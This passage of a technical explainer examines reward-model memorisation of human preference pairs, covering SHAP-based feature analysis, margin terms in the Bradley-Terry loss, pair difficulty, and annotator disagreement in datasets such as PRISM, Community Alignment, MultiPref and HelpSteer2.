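One candidate explanation is difficulty, where a pair counts as hard if the annotator rated the two responses almost equally. Models that haven't trained on a hard pair have little information about which response the annotator preferred, so TG should be around 0.5. Training on the pair could raise TM to nearly 1, for a CM of up to 0.5. An obvious pair has a TG close to 1 already, so its CM can't be high. If difficulty causes memorisation, CM should rise as the gap between the annotator's two ratings shrinks.

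The effect of ambiguity on memorisation depends on how many people judged the pair. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B and the models learn this perfectly. TG is then 0.7 if the annotator chose A and 0.3 if she chose B. When the dataset contains only her judgment, a model can memorise it whichever response she chose. But if ten people judged the same pair and split seven to three, no model can fit all ten judgments. The loss on them is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, so TM equals TG and CM is close to 0.

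A label error that reverses a pair's recorded preference changes its TG to exactly 1 − TG, because models that never trained on the pair are unaffected and the probability p they gave the original preference becomes 1 − p for the reversed one. If an annotator misclicks on a pair that would have had a TG of 0.95, the recorded preference has a TG of 0.05. The pair then has an extremely high CM if models memorise the mistake during training. Otherwise, they rank the pair against its recorded label whether or not they trained on it.

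An idiosyncratic preference can look much like an error, since most people would have chosen the other response. But a person's unusual tastes recur across her pairs, while errors are scattered, so CM should cluster by person, especially in a design that leaves out whole users.

Finally, if a reward model learns a shortcut such as "longer is better", TG should be high for pairs that follow the shortcut and low for pairs that violate it.

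| Explanation | TG | TM | CM | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (small human margin) | around 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | up to 0.5 | CM rises as the margin shrinks |
| Ambiguity, one judgment | share of people who agree with it | up to 1 | often moderate | other people split on the same pair |
| Ambiguity, many judgments | share of people who agree | about the same share | near 0 | conflicting labels in the dataset |
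| Label error on an obvious pair | near 0 | high if stored, otherwise low | very high or near 0 | the annotator changes her mind on a second look |
| Annotator idiosyncrasy | around 0.5 or below | high if learned | high | CM clusters by person |
| Surface feature follows a shortcut | high | high | near 0 | TG falls when the responses no longer differ in that feature |
| Surface feature violates a shortcut | low | high if stored, otherwise low | high or near 0 | TG rises when the responses no longer differ in that feature |

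Pairs with label errors, idiosyncratic preferences or violated shortcuts can all appear in the bottom right corner of the map. A high CM therefore fits several explanations, and we need the evidence in the last column to distinguish them.

### Predicting memorisation from features

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for properties of a pair that are associated with its position on the map. They annotated every response with 84 features, grouped into blocks: complexity (9 features, including length), emotion (28), dialogue acts such as apologising or giving an opinion (23), politeness (4), sycophancy (3), how far the response presents its writer as human (1), and "rule-based rewards" (16), which cover behaviours such as complying, refusing and adding disclaimers. They used standard language-processing tools to measure complexity, specialised classifiers for emotion and politeness, and a small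 OpenAI language model for sycophancy and the rule-based rewards.

For each pair, the difference in a feature is its value for the chosen response minus its value for the rejected one. If the chosen response has 120 words and the rejected one 80, the difference in length is +40. For a yes-or-no feature such as a disclaimer, the difference is +1 if only the chosen response has it, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise.

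They added information that came with the datasets, including the user's background, which language model wrote each response (in PRISM) and the user margin. In PRISM, the user margin is the difference between the two ratings. Community Alignment has no ratings, so they estimated a margin from cases in which different users judged the same responses.

These features cover the candidate explanations unevenly, and none of them measures label error. Margin helps test difficulty, and the many text features help test shortcuts. Disagreement between users is reflected only in the estimated margin in Community Alignment, and idiosyncrasy only in the groups a person belongs to.

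The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict TM, TG or CM from the features, and tested it on the 20% of pairs they had held back. This network is separate from the reward models and takes only the feature values as input, not the responses.

Verhoeven and colleagues computed SHAP values to see which features the network relied on. SHAP takes the difference between the network's prediction for one pair and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. Suppose the average predicted CM is 0.10 and the prediction for one pair is 0.45. SHAP might assign +0.25 to the margin, +0.20 to length and −0.10 to emotion, which sum to the difference of 0.35. A feature's share is how much the prediction changes when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. Verhoeven and colleagues then summed the values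 within each block.

That still leaves a value for every block on every pair, so they used two summaries. The mean absolute value is the average size of a block's SHAP values, ignoring sign. The harmonic mean rank ranks the blocks by size within each pair, then takes the harmonic mean of each block's ranks, counting only pairs in which the two responses differ on that block. Here is a made-up example with four pairs and two features.

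| Pair | SHAP value of length | SHAP value of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | 0 (neither response refuses) |
| B | −0.2 | 0 (neither response refuses) |
| C | +0.2 | 0 (neither response refuses) |
| D | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Length has the larger effect over the whole dataset, with a mean absolute value of 0.2 compared with 0.6/4 = 0.15 for refusal. Refusal has the larger effect when it occurs. It matters on only one pair but ranks first there, so its harmonic mean rank is 1, the best possible. Length ranks first on three pairs and second on the fourth, so its harmonic mean rank is 4/(1 + 1 + 1 + ½) = 1.14.

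### How much the features explain

On PRISM, the features explained 0.56 of the variance in TM, 0.52 in TG and 0.39 in CM. On Community Alignment, the figures were about 0.63, 0.38 and 0.33. This is respectable for a list of simple features, but it leaves more than 60% of the variance in CM unexplained on both datasets.

Some of that remaining variance can't be explained by any feature. Verhoeven and colleagues note that a feature that raises TM and TG equally cancels out of CM. Their estimates of TG are also noisy. If noise accounted for as much of the variance in CM as true differences did, even a perfect set of features would explain only half of it.

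The figures may also look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers split the pairs for this analysis without keeping each user's pairs together. A user's pairs share the same held-out models, and therefore much of the same error. PRISM includes enough detail about its users that a network could identify some of them by their combination of age, job, country and religion, and learn the results for their other pairs.

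The next table ranks the main blocks by their mean absolute SHAP value for CM on PRISM. The columns headed "alone" give the share of variance in CM that each block explains without the other blocks.

| Block | PRISM, SHAP | PRISM, alone | Community Alignment, SHAP | Community Alignment, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the writing model | 0.45 | 0.02 | – | – |
| User margin | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
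| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Rule-based rewards | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Dialogue acts | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| User background | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Conversation type and ratings | 0.06 | 0.09 | – | – |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Politeness | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Ranking the blocks by harmonic mean rank gives almost the same order. The values for TM and TG show where an effect on CM comes from. On PRISM, user margin affects TM much more than TG (0.35 against 0.11), while complexity affects TG more (0.36 against 0.15). Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM analysis with their larger reward model and found nearly the same ranking, so it doesn't depend on a single model size. But both analyses used the same data and the same kind of regression, so a problem with the data or the method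 would affect both.

### A large effect that explains almost nothing

The identity of the writing model has by far the largest SHAP value for CM on PRISM, yet it explains only 2% of the variance by itself. These results are compatible because the SHAP value measures how far a block of inputs moves the network's prediction when the network also has the other blocks, whereas the variance explained measures how accurate the predictions are when the network has only that block.

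The discrepancy is large. Verhoeven and colleagues don't state a unit for the SHAP values, but they are probably in standard deviations, because user margin has a mean of 0.83 for TM in Community Alignment, which would be implausible for a score between 0 and 1. If so, SHAP values with an average size of 0.45 have a mean square of at least 0.45² = 0.20. That is 20% of the variance in CM, ten times what the block explains alone.

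Interactions between features can produce such a gap. Suppose CM is one standard deviation above average when a strong writing model wins narrowly or a weak one wins by a wide margin, and one standard deviation below average when a strong model wins by a wide margin or a weak one wins narrowly. If all four cases are equally common, knowing only whether the winning model was strong or weak doesn't help predict CM, because half of each kind's pairs are above average and half are below. Knowing the margin as well predicts CM exactly. SHAP divides the credit equally between the two features, so the writing model gets a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 standard deviations even though it explains none of the variance alone.

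Correlated features can do the same by offsetting each other. Strong models probably tend to win by wider margins. If wide margins raise CM and strong models lower it, the two effects partly cancel in the raw data, and only a regression that includes both can separate them. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 and equal but opposite effects, each alone explains just 5% of the variance, but together they explain all of it. The network may also be wrong about some pairs, since SHAP attributes predictions to features whether or not the predictions are accurate.

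The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each of these contributes, but they show that the blocks overlap heavily. For TM on PRISM, the shares that each block explains alone add up to 1.38, while all the blocks together explain only 0.56. When features carry much of the same information, how credit is divided between them depends partly on which ones the network happened to use.

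On PRISM, complexity alone explains 0.00 of the variance in TG, although it has a SHAP value of 0.36 and Verhoeven and colleagues describe its effect as fairly linear. An effect of that size should explain at least 0.36² = 0.13, unless other features offset it. Neither ranking is fully reliable by itself. User margin is the most secure result because it comes first or second on both measures in both datasets. The case for the writing model is weaker because it rests only on the SHAP values.

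### Why these are associations

CM comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose which users' data each reward model trained on, so the difference between TM and TG is an effect of training on those data, plus noise. But the researchers did not assign features such as length to the pairs. Pairs that differ in length also differ in other ways, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

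In PRISM, for instance, the language models differ in how long their answers are, how often they refuse and how much people like them. If CM varies with the writing model, the reward models may be reacting to a recognisable style, or to some quality that none of the 84 features captures. User background raises the same problem in Community Alignment, where education level is closely tied to recruitment wave. On PRISM, the training loss includes the user margin, so the margin's link with TM may partly reflect the training method.

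Verhoeven and colleagues call their results associations, and suggest that establishing causes would take controlled edits to a reward model's internal representations. Researchers could also edit the data by having a single language model rewrite all the PRISM responses in the same style, keeping the recorded preferences, and training the 25 reward models again. If the style of the models that wrote the responses causes memorisation, CM should fall on the pairs where an unpopular model won. If CM stays the same, the cause lies in something the rewriting didn't change, such as the content of the responses.

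## Pair difficulty and the strength of one person's preference

On PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that among pairs with otherwise similar features, the more strongly a person preferred the chosen response, the more the model's ranking depended on training on that person's data. This is close to the opposite of what would follow if general rules were enough to rank easy pairs, because a reward model should then only need to memorise hard ones. The researchers conclude that reward models memorise the wrong pairs, but that conclusion depends on what makes a pair hard and on how the models were trained.

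### Three measures of difficulty

The user margin measures how hard a pair was for the annotator to judge. Someone who rates two responses 71 and 70 presumably found it harder to choose than someone who rates them 95 and 10. The measure works best if everyone uses the scale the same way. A margin of 15 is wide for a person who rates everything between 60 and 80, but modest for one who uses the whole range from 1 to 100.

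A user margin, the difference between one person's ratings of two responses, contains information that a bare preference lacks. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training methods that need rewards, those that need only differences between rewards, and those that need only comparisons. A click on the better response gives only a comparison, while two ratings also give a rough estimate of the difference in reward.

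The model margin is the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair, and it can be absolute or signed. The absolute margin ignores which response the person chose and is small when the two scores are close. The signed margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, so it is lowest when the model scores the rejected response much higher.

Held-out loss is −log P for a model that did not train on the pair. For a single model, it gives the same ordering as the signed gap, only reversed, because

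loss = log(1 + e^(−gap)).

A pair's loss and its reward gap can give different estimates of its difficulty when researchers average the loss over several models or take the gap from a model that trained on the pair. In the second case, the pair may look easy only because the model has memorised it.

Three invented examples show how much the strength of a person's preference can differ from the pair's difficulty for a reward model. One user asks when a bridge opened and rates a short correct answer 95 and a polished wrong one 10. A reward model that has not learned the date scores the polished answer higher. Another user rates two pancake recipes 71 and 70, and the model scores the one she preferred much higher because it is longer. A third user rates one poem 90 and another 20, but the model scores them almost equally.

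| Pair | User margin | Signed score gap | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge date | 85 | −2.0 | 2.13 |
| Pancake recipes | 1 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Poems | 70 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

The recipes are the hardest pair by user margin, the poems by absolute model margin, and the bridge date by held-out loss. The claim that reward models memorise hard pairs could therefore be true under one measure of difficulty and false under another.

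Held-out loss is the least suitable of the three for explaining memorisation, because a high held-out loss is nearly the same thing as a low TG, which leaves more room for a high CM. The user margin doesn't have this problem, since people gave their ratings before anyone trained a reward model on them.

### Strongly preferred pairs in PRISM

In the PRISM regression, the SHAP values for user margin rise with the margin, with slopes of 0.45 for TM, 0.14 for TG and 0.30 for CM. These slopes match the average sizes of the SHAP values if one unit of user margin is one standard deviation. In that case, a one standard deviation increase in the margin would raise predicted TM about three times as much as predicted TG. A plot by Verhoeven and colleagues shows the same pattern, with the effect on TM climbing steadily while the effect on TG stays near zero except at extreme margins.

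For example, if a narrowly preferred pair has a TM of 0.75 and a TG of 0.55, its CM is 0.20. If a similar but strongly preferred pair has a TM of 0.95 and a TG of 0.60, its CM is 0.35. The difference in CM comes mostly from TM.

CM did not rise as the user margin shrank. It should have risen if difficulty caused memorisation and models stored narrow preferences once they had trained on them. On PRISM, models seem to store narrow preferences less completely than strong ones. After three passes through the data, they still fit the narrow preferences less well, which leaves less for CM to measure.

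Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious pairs and memorise the difficult or controversial ones. Their models instead appear to pick out easy pairs in the training data and widen the score gap on them. This lowers the training loss at little risk, but the models cannot recognise similar pairs outside the training data.

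### What a model can know about a pair it has not trained on

Another figure from the same analysis is hard to reconcile with that last claim. User margin alone explains 30% of the variance in TG, more than any other block of features and not far below the 36% it explains in TM. If the relationships are linear, the correlations are about 0.55 and 0.60 respectively. Models that have not trained on a pair therefore tend to rank it better when the person's preference was strong. Yet user margin ranks only sixth among the blocks for TG by SHAP value.

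The two results are compatible because a held-out model has received only the two texts, never the person's ratings for the pair. The user margin can therefore be related to TG only through something in the texts, perhaps that one response refuses to help or that a weak language model wrote it. The regression includes many such features, so it can attribute the association to them instead of the margin. The margin's own slope for TG could therefore be close to zero even if a reward model recognised every easy pair it hadn't trained on.

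TM is different because the model sees the recorded preference during training. A person may strongly prefer a response for reasons that no text feature captures, and a model can still learn that preference by training on the pair. The difference between 0.45 and 0.14 therefore partly reflects what each group of models could have learned.

The shares of variance don't show whether strongly preferred pairs have higher CM before the regression adjusts for other features. In the raw data, CM rises with user margin only if TM rises faster than TG. Given correlations with user margin of 0.60 for TM and 0.55 for TG, that requires the standard deviation of TG to be less than about 1.1 times that of TM. The ratio may well be higher, since most pairs have a high TM and the estimates of TG are noisier. CM would then fall as user margin rises, even though the regression gives user margin a positive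 slope. This calculation assumes the published shares are accurate, which is risky because the shares for some other blocks are odd. Still, it is a reason to claim only that user margin predicts higher CM among pairs that are alike in the other measured features.

### Whether close calls are worth memorising

An ideal reward model probably would not memorise the pairs with the smallest user margins either. The woman who rated two pancake recipes 71 and 70 might well have reversed them the next day. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that had learned her tastes perfectly would give her recorded choice a probability only slightly above 0.5, whether or not it had trained on that pair. The pair's TM would be low because the model was accurate. Raising the probability to 0.95 would misrepresent a nearly random choice as a firm preference.

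The bridge pair, by contrast, has a wide user margin, and the held-out model gets it wrong. If training on the pair corrects the ranking, the pair will have a high CM and count as evidence of misallocation. But the pair is useful to memorise, because the person had a good reason for her choice and the model's general rules led to the wrong answer. More generally, a strongly preferred pair with a CM of 0.5 or more was not easy for the models that hadn't trained on it, even if it was easy for the person.

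Verhoeven and colleagues' argument is stronger for pairs that differ in a subtle but important way. Suppose a user rates a correct proof 80 and a proof with a small error 75. Careful readers would agree about which is better, and a model could benefit from storing the example. But the user margin could also be 5 for two equally good jokes. One person's ratings don't distinguish a subtle difference from an unimportant one, so a model that prioritised all narrow preferences would store both kinds of pair.

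### What the training loss rewards

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss may cause the misallocation, and call for research into its role. By itself, the loss tends to do the opposite, at least when one measures difficulty by the model margin. The size of its slope with respect to the score gap is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the labelled preference. This is 0.50 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Widening the gap from 0 to 2 reduces a pair's loss by 0.57, while widening it from 2 to 4 reduces it by only 0.11.

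The slope doesn't fully determine how fast a model learns a pair, however. It also matters how easily the gap can change. In a standard reward model, the last layer computes the gap as w·d, where w is the layer's weights and d is the difference between the model's internal states for the two responses. One training step on the pair, with learning rate η, changes those weights in a way that widens the gap by

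η(1 − P)|d|².

If d is ten times shorter for one pair than for another, the gap widens 100 times more slowly at the same value of P. If the two responses are identical, training cannot separate their scores at all. If people tend to give similar ratings to similar texts, this alone will make pairs with small user margins harder to fit.

The PRISM models were also not trained on the plain Bradley-Terry loss, because Verhoeven and colleagues put the user margin into it. They sorted the margins into quarters and replaced them with the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a scheme they took from Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Llama 2's developers subtracted this value, m, from the score gap:

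loss = −log σ(gap − m).

For a strongly preferred pair with m = 1, the chosen response must lead by one more point to reach the same loss as a pair with m = 0. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* puts a plus sign in front of the margin in its formula, which would have the reverse effect. The next table compares the two versions. Its last two columns show how far training would have to widen the gap before the slope fell to 0.12, and the probability of the recorded preference at that gap.

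| Loss | Slope at a gap of 2 | Gap where slope is 0.12 | Probability at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin, or m = 0 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| m = 1, subtracted | 0.27 | 3 | 0.95 |
| m = 1, added | 0.05 | 1 | 0.73 |

If the researchers subtracted the margin, they trained the models to put wider gaps between the responses in strongly preferred pairs, so a TM that rises with the user margin is partly an intended result of the training method. If they added the margin, the loss worked against the pattern they found, and something else must have outweighed that effect.

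Subtraction seems more likely. The printed formula has at least one other mistake: it subtracts the chosen response's score from itself instead of subtracting the rejected response's score. Verhoeven and colleagues also cite Llama 2 as the basis for their margin values, and TM does rise with the user margin. They quote the Llama 2 team's observation that the margin term improved performance on pairs with clearly different responses and worsened it on pairs with similar ones, which is much like the pattern in TM.

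The definitions of TM and TG leave the margin m out of the probabilities, and the results fit that better than the alternatives. Adding m would have given a strongly preferred pair with a score gap of 0 a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.50. TG would then have risen with the user margin along with TM, even if the models had learned nothing about the pair. Subtracting m would have lowered both.

The margin term can't be the whole explanation if the same effect appears without it. For Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues had no ratings to put into the loss, and user margin still had the largest SHAP value for CM. But that margin is estimated from agreement between people, so it measures something other than the strength of one person's preference. Retraining the PRISM models without the margin term would be a cleaner test, because it would show how much of the slope of 0.45 remains.

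### Six pairs from four ratings

PRISM's design could produce the same pattern even with a plain loss. Suppose a user rated four first-turn responses, with A highest, then B, C and D. Of the six pairs, A wins three, B wins two and loses one, C wins one and loses two, and D loses three.

If all four scores start out equal, each pair pushes the winner's score up by 0.5 units and the loser's down by 0.5. To keep the example simple, assume that training can move each score independently. After one step on all six pairs, the changes are

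- A: +1.5
- B: +0.5
- C: −0.5
- D: −1.5.

A and D are now 3 units apart, while neighbours in the ranking are 1 unit apart. If one unit equals one point of score, the models assign a probability of 0.95 to "A over D" and 0.73 to "A over B". The user margin between A and D is the sum of the three margins between neighbours, so it must be wider than any of them. TM therefore rises with user margin, even though every pair had the same loss and the same weight.

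TG doesn't get this boost, because the held-out models have trained on none of this user's six pairs. The effect thus goes into CM.

At least two-thirds of PRISM's pairs come from first turns, since the roughly 19,200 later turns supply at most one pair each. Both responses on a later turn come from the same language model, so users may also tend to rate them more similarly. If so, many of the pairs with small user margins have no companion pairs to reinforce them. Community Alignment instead pairs one winner with each of the three other responses, so all three gaps widen equally in the same calculation. Measuring the slope on PRISM's later turns alone would show how much of it depends on the first-turn rankings.

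### Training on hard pairs and on easy ones

Other researchers have studied difficulty by training models on only the hard or only the easy pairs and comparing the results. Many of them use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward for each response, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model. The difference between the two rewards in a pair serves as a model margin.

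Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used this margin to select hard pairs. They computed it with an existing DPO-trained model, kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed margins, and trained a separate two-billion-parameter reward model on them. They did this for one dataset of human preferences (SHP) and three of synthetic preferences, then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models.

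| Training data | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Training on the hardest pairs worked better than training on random ones for all four datasets, but beat training on the full dataset only for SHP. The gains also varied by question type. With Skywork, accuracy on difficult chat questions was about 78% after training on the hardest pairs, compared with 64% for random pairs and 69% for the full dataset. On reasoning questions, the hardest pairs led to only 61% accuracy, slightly worse than random pairs and far below the full dataset's 84%.

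Qi and colleagues justify their method by noting that, for pairs the selecting model ranks correctly, the slope of the loss is largest when the gap is close to zero. They therefore describe small-gap pairs as boundary cases from which a model can learn the most. This argument doesn't address how easily training can change the gap, which matters when the two responses are similar. It also describes the selected pairs poorly, because the method ranks pairs by signed gap and first selects those on which the selecting model favours the rejected response. If that model disagrees with more than 10% of a dataset's labels, the selected 10% contains only such disagreements and no boundary cases. Reward models often disagree with far more labels than that. The selected pairs might include valuable corrections as well as label errors, and their average benefit doesn't show the proportion of each.

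In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty according to the gap between the two responses' ratings, which came from language models. They used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 pairs from each level separately. Performance on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers, was best after training on easy pairs and fell as the pairs got harder.

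This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who also ran DPO on UltraFeedback, with an eight-billion-parameter model and about 6,100 pairs. Training on their hardest pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.5% for random pairs. The two studies used different base models and training settings, and they also defined "hard" differently. A pair like the bridge date, with one clearly better answer that a model nevertheless ranks second, would be among the hardest for Qi and colleagues and among the easiest for Pang and colleagues. The reverse would be true of the pancake recipes, so the two teams may have trained on largely different pairs.

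SelectiveDPO, a 2025 method, is harder to reconcile with the results of Qi and colleagues. As Pang and colleagues describe it, the method ranks pairs by DPO loss on validation data and discards the hardest. A high held-out loss means a low signed gap, so SelectiveDPO removes much the same kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep. Both choices could make sense on different datasets. Removing pairs where the model disagrees with the label should help if most of those labels are wrong, and training on them should help if most are valid preferences that the model hasn't learned.

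Part of the harm from hard pairs may also be specific to DPO. Pang and colleagues link this harm to likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both responses, including the preferred one. A standard reward model outputs a score and assigns no probability to the text of a response, so it has no direct counterpart to this problem. Pang and colleagues recommend training on the hard pairs in another way instead of discarding them.

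### Why better performance does not measure memorisation

These experiments compared models trained on different sets of pairs, using test questions from elsewhere, so they did not measure whether a model had memorised its training pairs. CM, by contrast, tests the model on the training pair itself.

A reward model's benchmark score does not show how much it has memorised. A model might memorise all 6,000 hard pairs in its training set and improve on RewardBench because some of them resemble the test questions. If the hard pairs are label errors, it might memorise them all and not improve. It might also improve by learning a general rule from the hard pairs, and it would then rank most of them correctly even if the pair being ranked had been left out of training. This last case would produce high TM, high TG and low CM, although the benchmark score could be the same as in the first.

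In the training curves that Pang and colleagues report, the loss fell faster on easy pairs, and the gap between the implied rewards grew larger. This resembles the rise of TM with user margin on PRISM. Because the DPO loss had no margin term, it also suggests that models fit clear preferences more readily even without one. But during the first pass through the data, the loss on each pair is computed before the model has trained on that pair, so a low loss reflects generalisation from other pairs. Only in later passes can the loss also reflect memorisation of the pair itself.

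## Label ambiguity and label error

A person's ratings show how strongly she preferred one response, but not whether other people would agree or whether she made a mistake. In a dataset with one label per pair, a preference most people share, a preference people disagree about, and a mistake all look the same.

A label is ambiguous when people reasonably disagree about which response is better. In MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some people prefer the long answer and others the short one, and each of them would probably make the same choice a week later.

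In the second case, there is no real difference between the responses. If they differ only in opening with "Sure" or "Of course", the annotator still has to pick one, and her choice is close to random.

In the third, the label is wrong, meaning the annotator would take it back on reflection. She may have clicked the wrong button or overlooked a mistake in a response. In HelpSteer2, another dataset with several annotators per pair, a user asked about an algorithm for finding a generator of a group of integers. One response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who didn't know what the sieve does could easily have preferred that response.

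Asking more questions would separate the three.

| Situation | The same person, asked again | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable disagreement | same choice | divided |
| No real difference | either choice | divided |
| Wrong label | other choice, once she sees the mistake | mostly the other choice |

Researchers rarely ask the same person twice, but a few datasets do include the judgments of several people on the same pair.

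### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and its annotators marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

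A pair counts as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

These counts alone don't show that people have different tastes, because a fairly modest error rate could produce just as much disagreement. Suppose that every pair had one right answer and that each annotator independently chose the wrong answer 12% of the time. Four annotators would then not all agree on 1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴ = 40% of pairs, which is about the rate in MultiPref.

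The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes of the divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
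| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because many pairs have more than one cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error.

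That conclusion is plausible, but the table supports it less firmly than it seems to. The last row counts errors in the responses. Annotators can disagree about such an error because some of them missed it or because they all saw it but cared about it to different degrees, and only the first is a label error. The table has no row for misclicks, and someone looking for the cause of a disagreement can nearly always find one. So if an annotator had clicked on the wrong necklace answer by accident, the three researchers would presumably have put the pair under length. They also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of just under 0.6 for both datasets.

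Pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses are better evidence of differing tastes. On HelpSteer2, a preference counted as significant only if the annotator scored one response at least two points above the other. Annotators are unlikely to do that by accident, but they could easily do it after missing a factual error.

### Confident predictions on tied pairs

The same team tested whether reward models can detect contested pairs. They trained eight-billion-parameter models on each dataset, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every annotator's label separately. They then measured how decisive the models were on 500 held-out examples, using the Bradley-Terry probability of whichever response the model scored higher, which is always at least 0.5.

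On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where the annotators agreed on a preference and 0.66 on pairs where most called a tie. For Skywork-Reward, a public reward model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 0.84 and 0.76. The models were about as decisive on diverging pairs as on pairs with an agreed winner, even after training on every annotator's label.

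Tied pairs make a memorisation map harder to interpret. Suppose that models that never trained on a tied pair favour response A with a probability of 0.76, and that the annotator is equally likely to choose either response. TG is then 0.76 if she chose A and 0.24 if she chose B. If training on the pair raises the probability of her choice to 0.95 either way, CM is 0.19 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. The second case looks exactly like a label error, although neither choice would have been wrong.

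Zhang, Wang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, so that a wide range can signal disagreement. These models were better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random diverging pair a higher disagreement score than a random agreed pair.

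### Agreement between users in Community Alignment

The most direct test of whether ambiguity causes memorisation comes from Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built and describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Many annotators saw the same opening prompts with the same four responses, and 2,582 of these sets have judgments from at least ten people. After the first turn, annotators always wrote their own prompts.

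Verhoeven and colleagues used the repeated prompts to calculate two measures of agreement. The first is the entropy of the users' choices,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of users who picked response i. They normalised it, presumably by dividing by log 4, its value when users spread their choices evenly over the four responses. If ten users all pick the same response, the normalised entropy is 0. If seven pick one response and the other three each pick a different one, it is 0.68.

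Their other measure is each pair's agreement margin, which is the share of users who picked the chosen response minus the share who picked the rejected one. With the same ten users, a pair from one of the seven who picked the favourite has a margin of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A pair in which one of the other three preferred their own pick to the favourite has a margin of −0.6, assuming the researchers kept the sign, as they did for their other features. Unlike entropy, which is a property of the whole set of responses, the margin also depends on whether the user sided with the majority.

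The next table gives the slopes from their regression, which are the expected changes in SHAP value when the measure rises by 1.

| Measure | TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of choices | −1.85 | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Agreement margin | +2.28 | +1.29 | +1.17 |

Reward models rank a preference pair better when more users agree on it, whether or not they were trained on that pair, and training on it also helps more. TM is much lower on pairs that users disagree about, so the models seem to rank these pairs poorly even after training on them. If models learned ambiguous preferences by rote, we would expect TM to be high on these pairs too.

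### Four users and one pair

Much of this result follows from simple arithmetic, which does not appear in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* Suppose that four users see the same prompt and the same two responses. Three prefer A and one prefers B. As with the seven-to-three split described earlier, a model that receives only the texts can't fit all the labels. If P is the probability it gives to A, its average loss on the four labels is

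−0.75 log P − 0.25 log(1 − P),

which is lowest at P = 0.75.

The user who preferred B therefore has a TM of 0.25. Models that leave out her vote train on three votes for A and none for B, so the best fit is P = 1 and her TG is 0. Her CM is 0.25. A user who preferred A has a TM of 0.75. Without his vote, two of the remaining three are for A, so his TG is 0.67 and his CM is about 0.08.

If only one user had judged the pair, it would resemble the café names, with a TG of 0.5 and a CM of up to 0.5. That maximum is twice the dissenting user's CM and six times the other users', even though the pair would be just as ambiguous.

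More generally, if k of n users prefer A, the CM is (n − k)/(n(n − 1)) for each user who chose A and k/(n(n − 1)) for each user who chose B. The table below averages CM over all users who judged a pair.

| Users | Split | TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
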